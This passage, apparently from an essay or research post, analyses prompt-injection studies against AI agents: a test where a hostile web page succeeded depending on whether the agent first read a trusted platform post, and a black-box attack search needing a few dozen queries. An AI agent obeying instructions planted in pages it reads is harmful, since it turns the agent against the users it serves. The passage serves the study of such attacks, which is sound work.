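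Even with so few trials, the difference is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent extended its trust in the platform to the website. If that is right, the same hostile page nearly always worked or nearly always failed depending on what the agent had read before it. But the post also contained instructions of its own, which the agent didn't see when it went to the site directly, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the history.

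Either way, the result supports a limited objection to the strong claim, namely that a hand-written attack can be highly reliable over repeated runs in a realistic agent. It provides no evidence that such an attack works across contexts. If anything, it illustrates how much an attack's success can depend on how it reaches the agent.

The argument about access is also somewhat weaker now. Eight months later, the search by Nasr and colleagues needed only the simulated agent's output, not gradients. Successful searches typically took a few dozen queries, with medians between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence. An attacker can get similar feedback from a commercial product by paying for an account and attacking that copy of the agent. However, the strangers' agents that later read the planted page will have different tasks and stored memories, and an attacker who writes by hand is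 no better able to test for those than one who runs a search.
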